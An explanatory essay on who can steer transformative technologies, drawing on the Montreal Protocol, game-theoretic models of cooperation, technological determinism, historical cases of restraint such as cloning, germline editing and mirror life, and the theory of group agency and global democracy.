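# Who can steer a transformative technology: states, coalitions or humanity as a whole?

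## What does it mean to manage a technology at the right level?

Some technologies affect people in every country, no matter where they are developed or used. Governing them may take one state, a group of states or the whole world acting together. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, air conditioners and, most of all, spray cans, are a well-documented case. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from harmful sunlight. The United States, then responsible for nearly half of the world's CFC use, banned them as propellants in most spray cans in 1978. Aerosol production there fell by nearly 95 per cent, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). But projections from the time of the Montreal Protocol,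 the 1987 treaty on these chemicals, suggested that one country could do little alone. The world would lose 50 per cent of its ozone layer by 2100 with no controls, 49 per cent if only the United States made the treaty's cuts, and 1.2 per cent under the treaty.

The United States had good reason to act, but it could not fix the problem alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that if the country made the treaty's cuts by itself, Americans would gain $1,373 billion in benefits, mostly from avoided cancers and cataracts, at a cost of $21 billion.

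A *transformative technology* is one whose development or use could change the prospects of humanity as a whole. Nuclear weapons, engineered organisms, climate engineering and advanced AI are the usual examples. CFCs, used as refrigerator coolants, qualify only because they damage the ozone layer, a side effect nobody recognized until chemists worked out where the gases went. A *level* is the scale at which someone makes a binding decision: one state, a coalition of some states, or the whole world. A decision can start at one level and move to another. The EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) reports that the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Every state has since ratified it.

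*Steering* means changing whether, when, in what form or for what use a technology develops, in a way that lasts after others have responded. Making the change last is the hard part, as CFC production shows. Tables published by the UNFCCC, the United Nations climate convention, cover the two main compounds, CFC-11 and CFC-12. The companies that reported their output made a combined 812,500 tonnes in 1974 and 599,400 in 1982, a drop of about a quarter. The American ban on CFC spray cans does not account for the whole drop, because shoppers had begun to avoid the cans before it. By 1987 growth in other uses and other countries had cancelled the drop, and production was back at 806,800 tonnes. In 2000, after the treaty, reporting companies made 34,500 tonnes. A decision too small to steer a technology can still make a larger one easier. The ban gave American firms a reason to look for substitutes,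 and those substitutes later made a treaty easier to accept.

### Four kinds of world-level order

People who call for "global control" of a technology may have quite different arrangements in mind.

*Global governance* consists of rules and bodies that states create, with no authority above the states themselves. They make treaties, set up secretariats and meet to revise what they agreed. Each body makes rules for a narrow field, such as banking, as BBVA OpenMind's *ethics and global governance* points out. The members of the Montreal Protocol can set a date for ending the use of a refrigerant, but the treaty gives them no authority over pathogens or missiles.

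*World government* is a much stronger idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes it as "all humankind united under one common political authority". Dante made the classic argument for it in the early fourteenth century, that when two equal rulers quarrel, only a third with authority over both can settle the matter. Albert Einstein applied much the same reasoning to a technology in 1946, when he proposed a world government with sole control of offensive weapons (quoted in an earlier version of the same entry). Thomas Hobbes thought individuals needed a sovereign to keep the peace among them, but that states needed one less. He held that leagues of states with no common power over them were lawful, and "profitable for the time they last".

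*Coordination* means that actors match their conduct to one another's without a central decision, as when traders settle on a shared language. It can be hard to recognise from outside. Many countries cut their CFC emissions before the Montreal Protocol took effect, and by more than it required. Sunstein reads these cuts, which might look like coordination, mainly as each country following its own interest, and adds that some may have moved early because they saw the treaty coming.

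The remaining possibility is *a decision by humanity as one agent*. For this, humanity would have to be a group agent, meaning a group organised so that it forms its own beliefs and preferences and acts on them. Universal ratification of a treaty would not be enough, because it consists of separate decisions by governments that happen to agree. A world government might not be enough either, since an emperor of the whole Earth would make decisions in humanity's place. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The term is broader than world government, and it applies whether or not humanity itself makes the decisions.

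Arguments about one of these arrangements often do not apply to another. The fear that a world government would become tyrannical is little reason to oppose a treaty on spray cans. The success of that treaty is also weak evidence that humanity could decide anything as a single agent.

### Five tests

Whether a state, a coalition or a worldwide body can manage a given technology depends on how it does on five points.

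- Coherence: can the actor reach a consistent decision? In 1987 the White House budget office doubted the case for strict CFC controls while the EPA wanted them, and the American position settled only after a cost-benefit study by the president's economic advisers.
- Reach: does its power extend to those who matter? The American ban of 1978 did not bind Imperial Chemical Industries, a British company and one of the world's largest CFC producers.
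- Enforcement: can it detect and stop defection, that is, actors breaking the common rule for their own gain? In November 2026 the Montreal Protocol's members were still trying to explain a gap between reported emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, and the levels that scientists observe in the air. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they responded by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily and asking for more analysis.
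- Speed: can it act before the technology is entrenched? Thirteen years separated the first warning about CFCs from the treaty, and over that period yearly sales of CFC-11 for closed-cell foam, on the UNFCCC figures, grew from about 62,000 tonnes to 160,000.
- Safety: can others prevent it from abusing its power, and correct it when it errs? Immanuel Kant expected a single monarchy over all nations to end in "the graveyard of freedom".

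An actor can pass some of these tests and fail others. In 1978 the United States moved fast and could police its own factories, but its authority ended at its borders. It did not stay coherent for long either. In 1982, under a new administration, members of the American delegation to the international talks indicated that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had learned since.

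The tests also conflict. Every state that joins an agreement extends the agreement's reach but adds another government that can delay or dilute it. Inspectors and police strong enough to catch any defector anywhere would be just as useful to a tyrant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant thought that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, so a universal despotism would eventually collapse into anarchy. On that view, a world monarchy could fail on safety first and on enforcement later.

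### Why countries fail to act together

Enforcement would matter much less if each country, following its own interest, ended up doing what was best for all. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes two common ways this can fail to happen. Suppose countries A and B must each decide whether to hold back a dangerous technology or press ahead with it. The table gives the results for A, with higher numbers being better. B faces the same choice with the roles reversed.

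| What happens | A's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| A presses ahead, B holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both press ahead | 2 | 2 |
| A holds back, B presses ahead | 1 | 1 |

Swapping just the top two numbers produces the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which A does better by pressing ahead whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 2 instead of 1 if B presses ahead. B reasons the same way, so both press ahead and get 2, although both would have had 3 by holding back. The name comes from a story about two suspects who each get a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both stayed silent. Goodwill and better information do not remove the difficulty, because even a country that knows the other will hold back gains by pressing ahead.

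In the *assurance game*, or stag hunt, A's best result is mutual restraint. The second name comes from Rousseau's hunters, who can bring down a stag together but may each be tempted to chase a hare. A wants to hold back if B will and press ahead if B won't, so A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. If the numbers are treated as amounts and B holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A, and pressing ahead is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better only when *p* is above one half. If being the only one to hold back were a disaster, worth −7 instead of 1, A would need to be more than 90 per cent sure that B would hold back. Two countries that both prefer mutual restraint can therefore end up in a race simply because they mistrust each other, and inspection that lets each see what the other is doing may be enough to prevent it.

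In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs themselves have to change. If a country that presses ahead while the other holds back loses 2, its payoff from cheating falls from 4 to 2, below the 3 it would get by complying. The dilemma then becomes an assurance game, in which trust is still a problem but a more tractable one. Trade sanctions, such as those in the Montreal Protocol, can change payoffs in this way. So can repeated dealings, if each country expects the other to answer cheating in kind.

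The United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, so it had no incentive to cheat. Sunstein therefore denies that ozone depletion was a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks it plausible that many other governments would make significant cuts only if others did too, which resembles an assurance game. Developing countries did not consider cuts worthwhile unless they were paid. Because these incentives differed, a treaty that suited only one group of countries would probably have failed.

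The ozone layer is also a *global public good*, a benefit that reaches every country whether or not that country helped pay for it. This invites *free-riding*, which means enjoying the benefit while leaving the cost to others. Suppose a measure costs 10 and brings a benefit of 1 to each of a hundred countries. The world gains 100, but no country will pay for the measure alone, since it would spend 10 to get 1. If one country is so large or so exposed that its own benefit is 12, it will pay, and the other ninety-nine can free-ride.

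By the EPA's figures, the United States was in that position with ozone, and it still had a strong motive to bring in everyone else. The treaty raised the expected American benefit from $1,373 billion to $3,575 billion, while the American cost stayed at $21 billion. These estimates rest on disputable projections of skin cancer as far ahead as 2165, and Sunstein acknowledges that the agency may have had an interest in making the treaty look good. But the perceived payoffs matter more than the true ones for explaining what governments did.

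### Who can decide and who may

So far, the "right level" has meant the level at which someone is able to do the job. It also has a moral sense, the level at which those who decide have the right to do so. These levels can differ. Suppose a single state could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. One state might be enough to do the job, but people everywhere would live with the altered climate, and most of them would have had no say in it. Conversely, everyone may have a claim to take part in a decision when no institution exists through which they could.

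Philosophers disagree about who is entitled to a say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Democracy* sets out two main answers: everyone who is subject to a rule, or everyone whom a decision significantly affects. The two answers differ over citizens of a country outside the World Trade Organization, who are not subject to its rules but feel the effects of the tariff system those rules shape. Democratic procedure alone cannot settle the dispute, because any vote on who should take part already needs a list of voters.

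For technologies that affect everyone, the second answer points to the world level almost by definition. That doesn't mean everyone must carry the same burden. During the ozone negotiations, India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had been responsible for over 90 per cent of its CFCs. The treaty needed developing countries to join, since production could otherwise have moved there, and they had a fair case for easier terms. They got more time to comply, and money. People not yet born had at least as much at stake, but no institution in 1987, at any level, could have consulted them. One estimate, which ran to 2165, counted deaths among many such people.

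## Can anyone steer the course of a technology?

The choice between states, coalitions and humanity as a whole matters only if a decision by one of them can change what happens to a technology. *Technological determinism* is the view that such decisions change little. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe notes that critics mostly use the label to dismiss claims they reject, and he sorts the claims behind it. Determinists stress two tendencies: technology develops with a momentum of its own, and it shapes society more than society shapes it. Only the first directly challenges the idea that anyone can steer a technology, and a person can accept either without the other. For example, someone may think that the car remade cities in ways nobody intended, but that governments could have kept cars out.

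Determinist claims also vary in strength. Nick Bostrom's "Technological Completion Conjecture" holds that unless technological development stops, people will acquire all the important basic capabilities in the long run. Cremer and Kemp (2024) treat it as a leading example of determinist thinking about catastrophic risk in *Democratising Risk*. Read literally, the conjecture allows a delay of three hundred years and leaves open which capabilities come first. The economist Matt Clancy reaches a similar position from the study of innovation in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*. He thinks that policy can greatly change the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major paradigms probably arrive eventually. Steering, as defined earlier, includes lasting changes to when a technology arrives and in what form, so Clancy's view leaves plenty of room for it. To rule out steering, a determinist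 would have to show that such changes don't last.

### From rediscovery to displacement

The argument that no one can steer a technology has two steps. First, several people tend to arrive at the same useful invention independently, so one inventor's refusal cannot stop it. Second, once the invention exists, military and economic competition rewards those who adopt it, and those who abstain lose ground until they adopt it too or a rival displaces them.

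Different people have often made the same discovery or invention independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent documents for the telephone at almost the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases. Robert Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* concludes that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators study the problem. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, by the patent scholar Mark Lemley, says that two or more independent teams arrive at almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time.

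But a list of independent discoveries cannot show how common they are. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that count all the discoveries in a field. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that someone had beaten them to their current project. If they were on average halfway through, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. A study of structural biology from 1999 to 2017 found more than one team working independently on 2.9 per cent of proteins. The rate in American patents was far lower, around 0.02 per cent.

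These rates allow a rough estimate of what happens if a discoverer gives up. If someone else has a 3 per cent chance of making the discovery each year, the chance that nobody makes it in twenty years is 0.97²⁰, or 54 per cent. At 2 per cent, it is 67 per cent. So one person's decision to drop an ordinary idea may well delay it for a generation. Ideas that look important beforehand attract more people, so someone else is more likely to make the discovery. The most popular group of proteins in the biology data drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. At 10 per cent a year, a rate Clancy offers as an illustration, the chance that an idea goes undiscovered for twenty years falls to 12 per cent.

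Transformative technologies usually look important beforehand, so the first step of the argument is probably sound for them. But that step doesn't establish determinism. Independent inventors read the same journals and often seek the same kinds of grant, so a decision that changes those conditions affects all of them at once. Merton's own formula makes inevitability depend on how many investigators are paying attention, which funders and governments can influence. The First World War redirected research by accident. Citations to work from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent as a share of the total, and the topics of the two scientific communities drifted further apart each year until the war ended. Soviet and American mathematicians diverged too. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem he had failed to solve for twenty years to a Soviet colleague, and learned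 that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

Dafoe explains the second and third steps with a mechanism he calls *military-economic adaptationism*. Societies try different tools and ways of organising themselves. Through war and trade, societies whose choices make them stronger expand or attract imitators, while weaker ones shrink, copy them or disappear. This can happen without any ruler wanting it, because even a king who hates gunpowder will either buy cannon or soon face enemies who have them.

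The main condition Dafoe attaches to this is scale. Within one laboratory or one decade, people make real choices, and accounts that stress those choices are right. Over centuries and across many societies, the filter removes most of the choices that went against it. The mechanism also depends on competition, so it should weaken where rivals are distant or at peace. Tokugawa Japan is the standard example of a state steering a technology under such conditions. Its rulers restricted firearms for about 250 years while keeping most foreigners out, but the arrangement did not long survive the arrival of American warships in 1853.

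Dafoe's mechanism doesn't favour technologies that are good for people, or even technically superior ones. Cremer and Kemp point out that early industrial water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines. Owners chose steam because they could put the engines in towns, where there was a large and desperate workforce. Cremer and Kemp count this against determinism. It does refute the idea that the best machine wins, but it fits Dafoe's mechanism, since the owners adopted what gave them an advantage. A harder problem for the mechanism is a technology that would harm its adopter as much as anyone else. Competition gives nobody a reason to build that, unless they misjudge it or want to threaten others with it.

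### Does history follow laws of its own?

A more sweeping version of determinism, which does not depend on competition, holds that humanity's overall conduct follows fixed laws, whatever individuals choose. The Victorian writer Winwood Reade thought that a man was free as an individual and "as a species the offspring of necessity". Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, discusses this claim because it would mean that civilisation deserves neither praise nor blame. The claim relies on *scale separation*, in which small events average out and large patterns can be described without them. Each gas molecule moves in a complicated way, yet pressure and temperature respond predictably to a change in volume. Market prices and public opinion might likewise follow their own dynamics, whatever any one person does.

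Averaging smooths out more variation when there are more parts. If the parts vary independently and to a similar degree, their average varies 1/√*N* as much as a single part does. For the roughly 10²² molecules in a litre of air, that is about one part in a hundred billion. For the 193 member states of the United Nations it is 7 per cent, and for the nine states with nuclear weapons it is 33 per cent. The political science article *Historical contingencies in the evolution of states and their militaries* argues that the law of large numbers does not apply to war because there are few players, and that armed forces are so tightly organised that a small shock can spread from the lowest level to the highest. This is a problem for determinism, because selection is supposed to be strongest in military rivalry between a few great powers.

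Sandberg's own reply comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Much of history depends on new ideas, and nobody can predict an idea in full without already having it. An idea that starts with one person can spread through a society. Sandberg compares this with an earthquake, which begins when a single crystal grain slips under strain and makes its neighbours move. The distribution of earthquake sizes is very regular, but the timing and size of any particular earthquake depend on individual grains. Unlike rocks, people also build lasting structures that change what happens afterwards. The Bretton Woods conference of 1944 set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank and put the dollar at the centre of world finance. Its outcome depended on the ideas of the particular people in the room and on some accidents of the meeting. Small groups also produced the World Wide Web and the rules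 for who may order a nuclear strike.

This is a good answer to the claim that individuals never matter, but a weaker one to the question of whether they can steer, because a grain that sets off an earthquake does not steer it. Popper's argument even poses a problem for people who try to steer, since if nobody can foresee new ideas, nobody can foresee how those ideas will affect a plan. To show that people steered a technology rather than just disturbed its course, one needs evidence that the result resembled what they intended and that it lasted after others reacted.

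Bretton Woods partly passes the test. The delegates wanted stable exchange rates and got them for roughly a quarter of a century, until the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971 and the major currencies began to float. The two institutions they designed outlived that system and took on other work. Sandberg also considers the opposite worry, that history is too unpredictable to have any structure people could act on, and answers that institutions exist largely to reduce uncertainty. He gives the medieval Catholic Church as an example of integrated action on a very large scale. Some organisations can hold a course for decades, which is enough for steering, whether or not humanity as a whole could ever act in that way. Popper himself recommended small reforms whose results people could check and undo, a modest kind of steering that his argument about prediction does not rule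 out.

### The record of restraint

If technological determinism were right, people would rarely forgo a powerful technology they could have had. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists possible examples, including nuclear-powered aircraft, Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up. Between 31 and 38 states pursued or considered nuclear weapons programmes, and most abandoned the effort. Maas later reported a collection of about 160 cases, many of which still needed proper study.

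The motives in these cases are mixed. English investors left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Soviet officials stopped OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network. The Indian bomb was late partly because of bureaucratic infighting. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because history books give far more space to weapons that were built than to those that were not. He also thinks that later observers are too quick to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. It is just as easy to mistake technical limits for restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine and better suited to touring, but batteries remained poor for most of a century, so restraint may have had little to do with it.

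AI Impacts, the research group co-founded by Katja Grace, uses a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if an actor could expect substantial value from a technology and held back out of concern for harms that would not directly affect that actor. The sawmills fail this test, and so does any project abandoned because it cost too much. Grace's candidates include geoengineering, the genetic engineering of humans, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value forgone by not using geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. That is a huge temptation for the world as a whole, but a smaller one for any single government, which would get only its own share of the benefit and would take most of the blame if harmful weather followed.

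Three cases from biology allow a closer look at who decided, how badly anyone wanted the technology, and what came of the decision.

Human cloning became a realistic possibility in February 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning within weeks, and nineteen European states signed a ban in January 1998. The UN General Assembly called for prohibition in a non-binding declaration in 2005, and the United States never passed a federal law against cloning a child. There has been no verified birth of a cloned child, but few people wanted one. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and infertile couples already had in vitro fertilisation. Meanwhile, scientists kept developing the technique. American researchers used it to make human stem cells in 2013, and a Chinese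 team reported two cloned monkeys in 2018. The bans have so far helped to prevent one use of the technology, though weak demand was probably part of the reason too.

A single scientist defied an international call for restraint on heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that descendants inherit. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to bring edited embryos to birth before the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 to make them resistant to HIV, although doctors already had a simple way to prevent infection from the father. A third edited child was born in 2019. That December a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and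 China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

The summit's statement therefore failed to prevent the first births. The years since then are better evidence for restraint, because by the end of 2025 no other researcher had announced such a birth, even though many clinics had the necessary skills. Medical demand is low here too, because couples who carry a genetic disease can usually test their embryos and choose a healthy one. Demand could grow if editing seemed likely to produce taller or cleverer children. In 2025 American start-ups began raising money for research on editing embryos, which suggests the taboo has delayed this technology but may not stop it.

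Mirror life is the only one of the three that scientists called to halt before anyone could make it. The building blocks of life have a handedness, like gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed amino acids, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might escape both the immune defences of people, animals and plants and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They estimated that building one was at least a decade away, and asked researchers not to try and funders not to fund it. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells themselves, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who gave up her project.

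During 2025 the campaign continued at meetings in Paris and Manchester, where participants argued about how far short of a complete mirror cell research should stop. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and some chemists objected to limits on components such as a mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins. At the end of that year there was no treaty, and restraint still depended on scientists' promises and funders' policies. There was little demand for a complete mirror cell, since chemists can make mirror molecules without one. It is too early to say that the campaign prevented mirror cells, because the technology is at least ten years away and none would be expected within a year or two even without a campaign.

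All three cases fit Dafoe's mechanism well, because no country that held back expected to lose a war or a market by doing so. Nuclear weapons are the most important exception. Some states gave up their programmes despite strong military reasons to want the weapons, which a simple theory of selection does not predict. However, some of those states had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and the weapons still spread to nine countries. Weather warfare is another possible exception. The United States seeded clouds during the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and cut enemy supply lines, and a 1976 treaty banned hostile uses of such techniques. Cremer and Kemp think the treaty curtailed further research. But the American programme had ended four years earlier, with doubtful results, so the treaty may have formalised a retreat that had already begun.

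Maas is guarded about the prospects for restraining AI. He finds that restraint was easier in the past when a technology took a long time to build and made no money until it was finished, when one institution controlled the whole effort, or when the public found the technology repugnant. These conditions are absent or weaker in AI, which has many profitable uses well short of the most dangerous systems.

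### Too early to know, too late to change

Even when nobody is racing to develop a technology, it can be hard to control because of timing. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. CFCs were first controlled more than forty years after they came into use, and the controls still worked, largely because chemical firms could find substitutes.

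One proposed way around the dilemma is to slow dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. Cremer and Kemp object that this requires knowing which technologies that do not yet exist will be risky, which is the knowledge Collingridge said was missing. They also doubt that finely adjusting the pace of many linked fields would be easier to manage than an outright ban.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) treats the dilemma as a problem of learning. People can learn about a technology by waiting, forgoing its benefits meanwhile, or by using it, which is risky if the use cannot be undone. In a made-up example, a technology has a value of 10 if it is safe and −30 if it is dangerous, with a 30 per cent chance of danger. Releasing all of it now has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2. If waiting a year would reveal whether it is safe but lose a tenth of the benefit, waiting is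 worth 0.7 × 9 = 6.3. If only use can reveal whether it is safe, society can release a tenth now and the rest next year if it proves safe, which is worth 0.7 × (1 + 8.1) − 0.3 × 3, or about 5.5.

The paper's remedy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a firm may take a technology at each stage, which the regulator raises or holds as evidence comes in. Of the rules that work whatever the firm privately wants or believes, this is the only one the regulator would still want to keep when the time came to apply it. On this reasoning, the paper considers the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments premature, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm by mid-2026 and people had learned a great deal from building them.

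Gradual release only helps if a small mistake does small damage. With a self-replicating organism, a tenth of a release could do as much harm as a full one. In the example above, the last term then becomes 0.3 × 30 and the value of the trial falls to about −2.6, which is worse than never starting. This is the best argument for stopping mirror life while we still know little about it. The scientists who warned about it did not need to build a mirror bacterium to see the danger, because they could work out much of it from what biologists already knew about immunity.

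Advanced AI may have a similar threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments could lose the option of restraint if they allow even one catastrophically dangerous system to be developed or released, because it is prohibitively difficult to verify that every copy of a trained model is gone. They would then have to control all the hardware that could run the model, which is much harder than restricting the training of new models. Those who could act before that point may not want to. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) sees a "catastrophic mismatch between leverage and interest" among those who could govern AI, made worse by commercial incentives to move fast while governments fall behind.

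## Can humanity as a whole make decisions?

The bans, treaties and pledges that have restrained technologies came from governments, firms and groups of scientists. Humanity could make such a decision itself only if it were a group agent. List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009), in *Can there be a global demos?*, use a deliberately thin definition of an agent as a system that has beliefs and preferences about the issues it faces, and acts on its beliefs to satisfy those preferences as far as it can. People, cats and dogs are agents on this definition, and a thermostat is one at a stretch, but a rock is not. An agent does not have to be conscious, so humanity could be one without having a mind in any richer sense.

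Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit extended this account of agency to groups. On their account, a group becomes an agent when it has an organisational structure, meaning rules, procedures and conventions through which its members decide and act. In a company, the directors might adopt a sales target and a forecast, and the staff then act on both. An employee who privately doubts the forecast still works to it, and the target stays in place even if half the staff leave. Pettit and David Schweikard require that the members set common goals, build up a shared body of judgements to guide them, and settle who is to act on each occasion. *What 'We'?* (Lawford-Smith 2015) relaxes these conditions. One person can do all this for the group, provided at least two people take the results into account in their own decisions, but humanity does not meet even this weaker standard.

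List and Koenig-Archibugi give the example of passengers who happen to share a subway carriage. Each passenger is an agent, and all of them may want the train to arrive on time, but they are not a group agent because they have no way of forming a view or acting on it together. They could become one, for instance by choosing someone to direct them in a fire. Nearly everyone alive is a citizen of some state, and well-run states are group agents, but that does not make humanity as a whole a group agent.

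### How sensible votes can add up to a contradiction

Setting up a procedure does not guarantee agency, because the procedure may produce contradictory beliefs. This could happen if three states vote by majority on whether a technology is dangerous, whether they should restrict it if it is dangerous, and whether they should restrict it.

| | It is dangerous | If it is dangerous, restrict it | Restrict it |
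|---|---|---|---|
| State A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State B | Yes | No | No |
| State C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each state's answers are consistent. B thinks the technology is dangerous but does not think the danger justifies a restriction, while C would restrict a dangerous technology but thinks this one is safe. As a group, however, they hold that the technology is dangerous, that they should restrict it if it is dangerous, and that they should not restrict it, a result known as the *discursive dilemma*.

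Replacing majority voting with another formula does not solve the problem. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss their earlier proof that no procedure meeting a few minimal conditions always gives consistent results. The conditions are roughly that the procedure accepts any consistent views the members may hold, counts the members equally, applies the same rule to every proposition, and reaches a verdict on each. The example shows why these conditions conflict. "It is dangerous", "if it is dangerous, restrict it" and "do not restrict it" each have two supporters out of three, so a rule that treats members and propositions alike must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them gives the contradiction above. Rejecting them commits the group to saying that the technology is safe, that danger would not be a reason to restrict it, and that they should restrict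 it anyway, which is also a contradiction in standard logic.

The group therefore has to give something up. With *premise-based voting*, the states vote only on the first two questions and deduce the answer to the third. They restrict the technology for a reason they can apply to the next one, but two of the three states opposed the restriction. The procedure is meant to make policy follow the evidence, yet it also gives B a motive to misreport the evidence. If B votes that the technology is safe, the first premise fails and the states don't restrict it.

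Voting only on the conclusion avoids this and leaves the technology unrestricted, but the group then has no stated reasons for its decision. A cannot tell from the result that better evidence of danger would persuade C but not B.

*Delegation* can also avoid inconsistency. If one state or one panel decides everything, the group is as consistent as that decider, but the other members lose their equal say. A milder version lets a scientific panel judge whether the technology is dangerous and leaves the policy to the states. In the example, a majority already accepts that they should restrict a dangerous technology, so the panel's finding would determine the policy, and every government would want to choose the panel.

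The states could also require more than two-thirds support for any collective judgement. This would prevent the group from accepting three claims that contradict one another. If each claim had that much support, fewer than a third of the members would reject each one, so at least one member would accept all three, which no consistent member can do. But under this rule A, B and C would reach no verdict on anything, and the technology would go ahead by default.

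National parliaments face the same dilemma whenever they vote on linked questions, and they usually cope with it because they have settled procedures and members who accept the results. The dilemma therefore does not rule out humanity passing the test of coherence, but people would first have to agree on a procedure and on which of these drawbacks to accept.

### Could there be a world people?

A *demos* is a people that can govern itself democratically. List and Koenig-Archibugi think that the debate about a global demos has treated two questions as one. The *compositional* question is who belongs to the demos. One familiar answer is everyone whom a decision may affect, and another is those who share an identity and care about each other's fate, which usually means a nation. Where these answers differ, people can try to widen their sense of identity or to limit the effects of one country's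 decisions on others. Neither always works, and limiting the effects would be very hard with an organism that spreads by itself.

The *performative* question is whether a group with a given membership can function. List and Koenig-Archibugi give the example of Iraq after the 2003 invasion, when Iraqis were at first too divided to govern themselves as one people, however desirable that was. A group passes if it has the *capacity for democratic agency*, meaning that it could be organised democratically so that it acts as a state does. The organisation need not exist yet, but it must be achievable from present circumstances.

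In practice, they say, this takes two things. The first is *external coherence*, which means that the group's collective preferences must be consistent. Suppose the world is choosing between emission cuts by all countries, cuts by rich countries only, and no cuts. A third of people rank the options in that order. Another third prefer cuts by the rich, then no cuts, then cuts by all. The rest prefer no cuts, then cuts by all, then cuts by the rich. Majorities then prefer cuts by all to cuts by the rich, cuts by the rich to no cuts, and no cuts to cuts by all, so whatever the world chose, a majority would prefer something else. List and Koenig-Archibugi propose to measure coherence by how rarely such cycles occur. If every possible ranking were equally common, cycles would become more likely as the numbers of people and options grew, but even slight departures from that assumption can reduce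 the risk sharply. Researchers have found surprisingly few cycles in real preferences, though none of the studies that List and Koenig-Archibugi knew of had looked across national borders.

The second requirement is *internal cohesion*. If the middle group in the example grew to 52 per cent of the world, the cycle would disappear, because that group's ranking would be the majority's. But the other 48 per cent would disagree as much as before and might refuse to go along. Cohesion does not require everyone to want the same thing. On this account, it depends more on *meta-agreement*, which is agreement about what the dispute is about. The simplest sign of meta-agreement is that the options fit on a line, such as from strict to lax, so that everyone has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it on either side. The economist Duncan Black proved that majority preferences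 cannot then form a cycle, and that the favourite of the person in the middle beats or ties with every other option.

List and Koenig-Archibugi measure this kind of cohesion by the largest share of the group whose preferences fit a single line. The climate example scores two-thirds, because any two of its three groups fit a line but all three do not. This is the lowest score possible with three options, though it may sound like broad agreement. At least one option must be ranked last by no more than a third of the people, and everyone else fits a line with that option in the middle. The measure therefore needs careful interpretation, and List and Koenig-Archibugi compare it to a simple and fallible medical test.

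Their evidence that cohesion can grow comes from the talks that created the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. In the mid-1990s governments fell into three camps. The first wanted a strong, independent court, and preferred a court under the UN Security Council to a weak one. The second feared that the great powers would use the court against weaker states, so it wanted a weak court or none, but preferred an independent court to one under the Council. The third wanted the Council in charge, and preferred a weak court to an independent one that might indict its soldiers. If any two camps could outvote the other, these preferences form a cycle like the one in the climate example. Yet in July 1998, 120 governments voted for a strong court, 7 voted against and 21 abstained.

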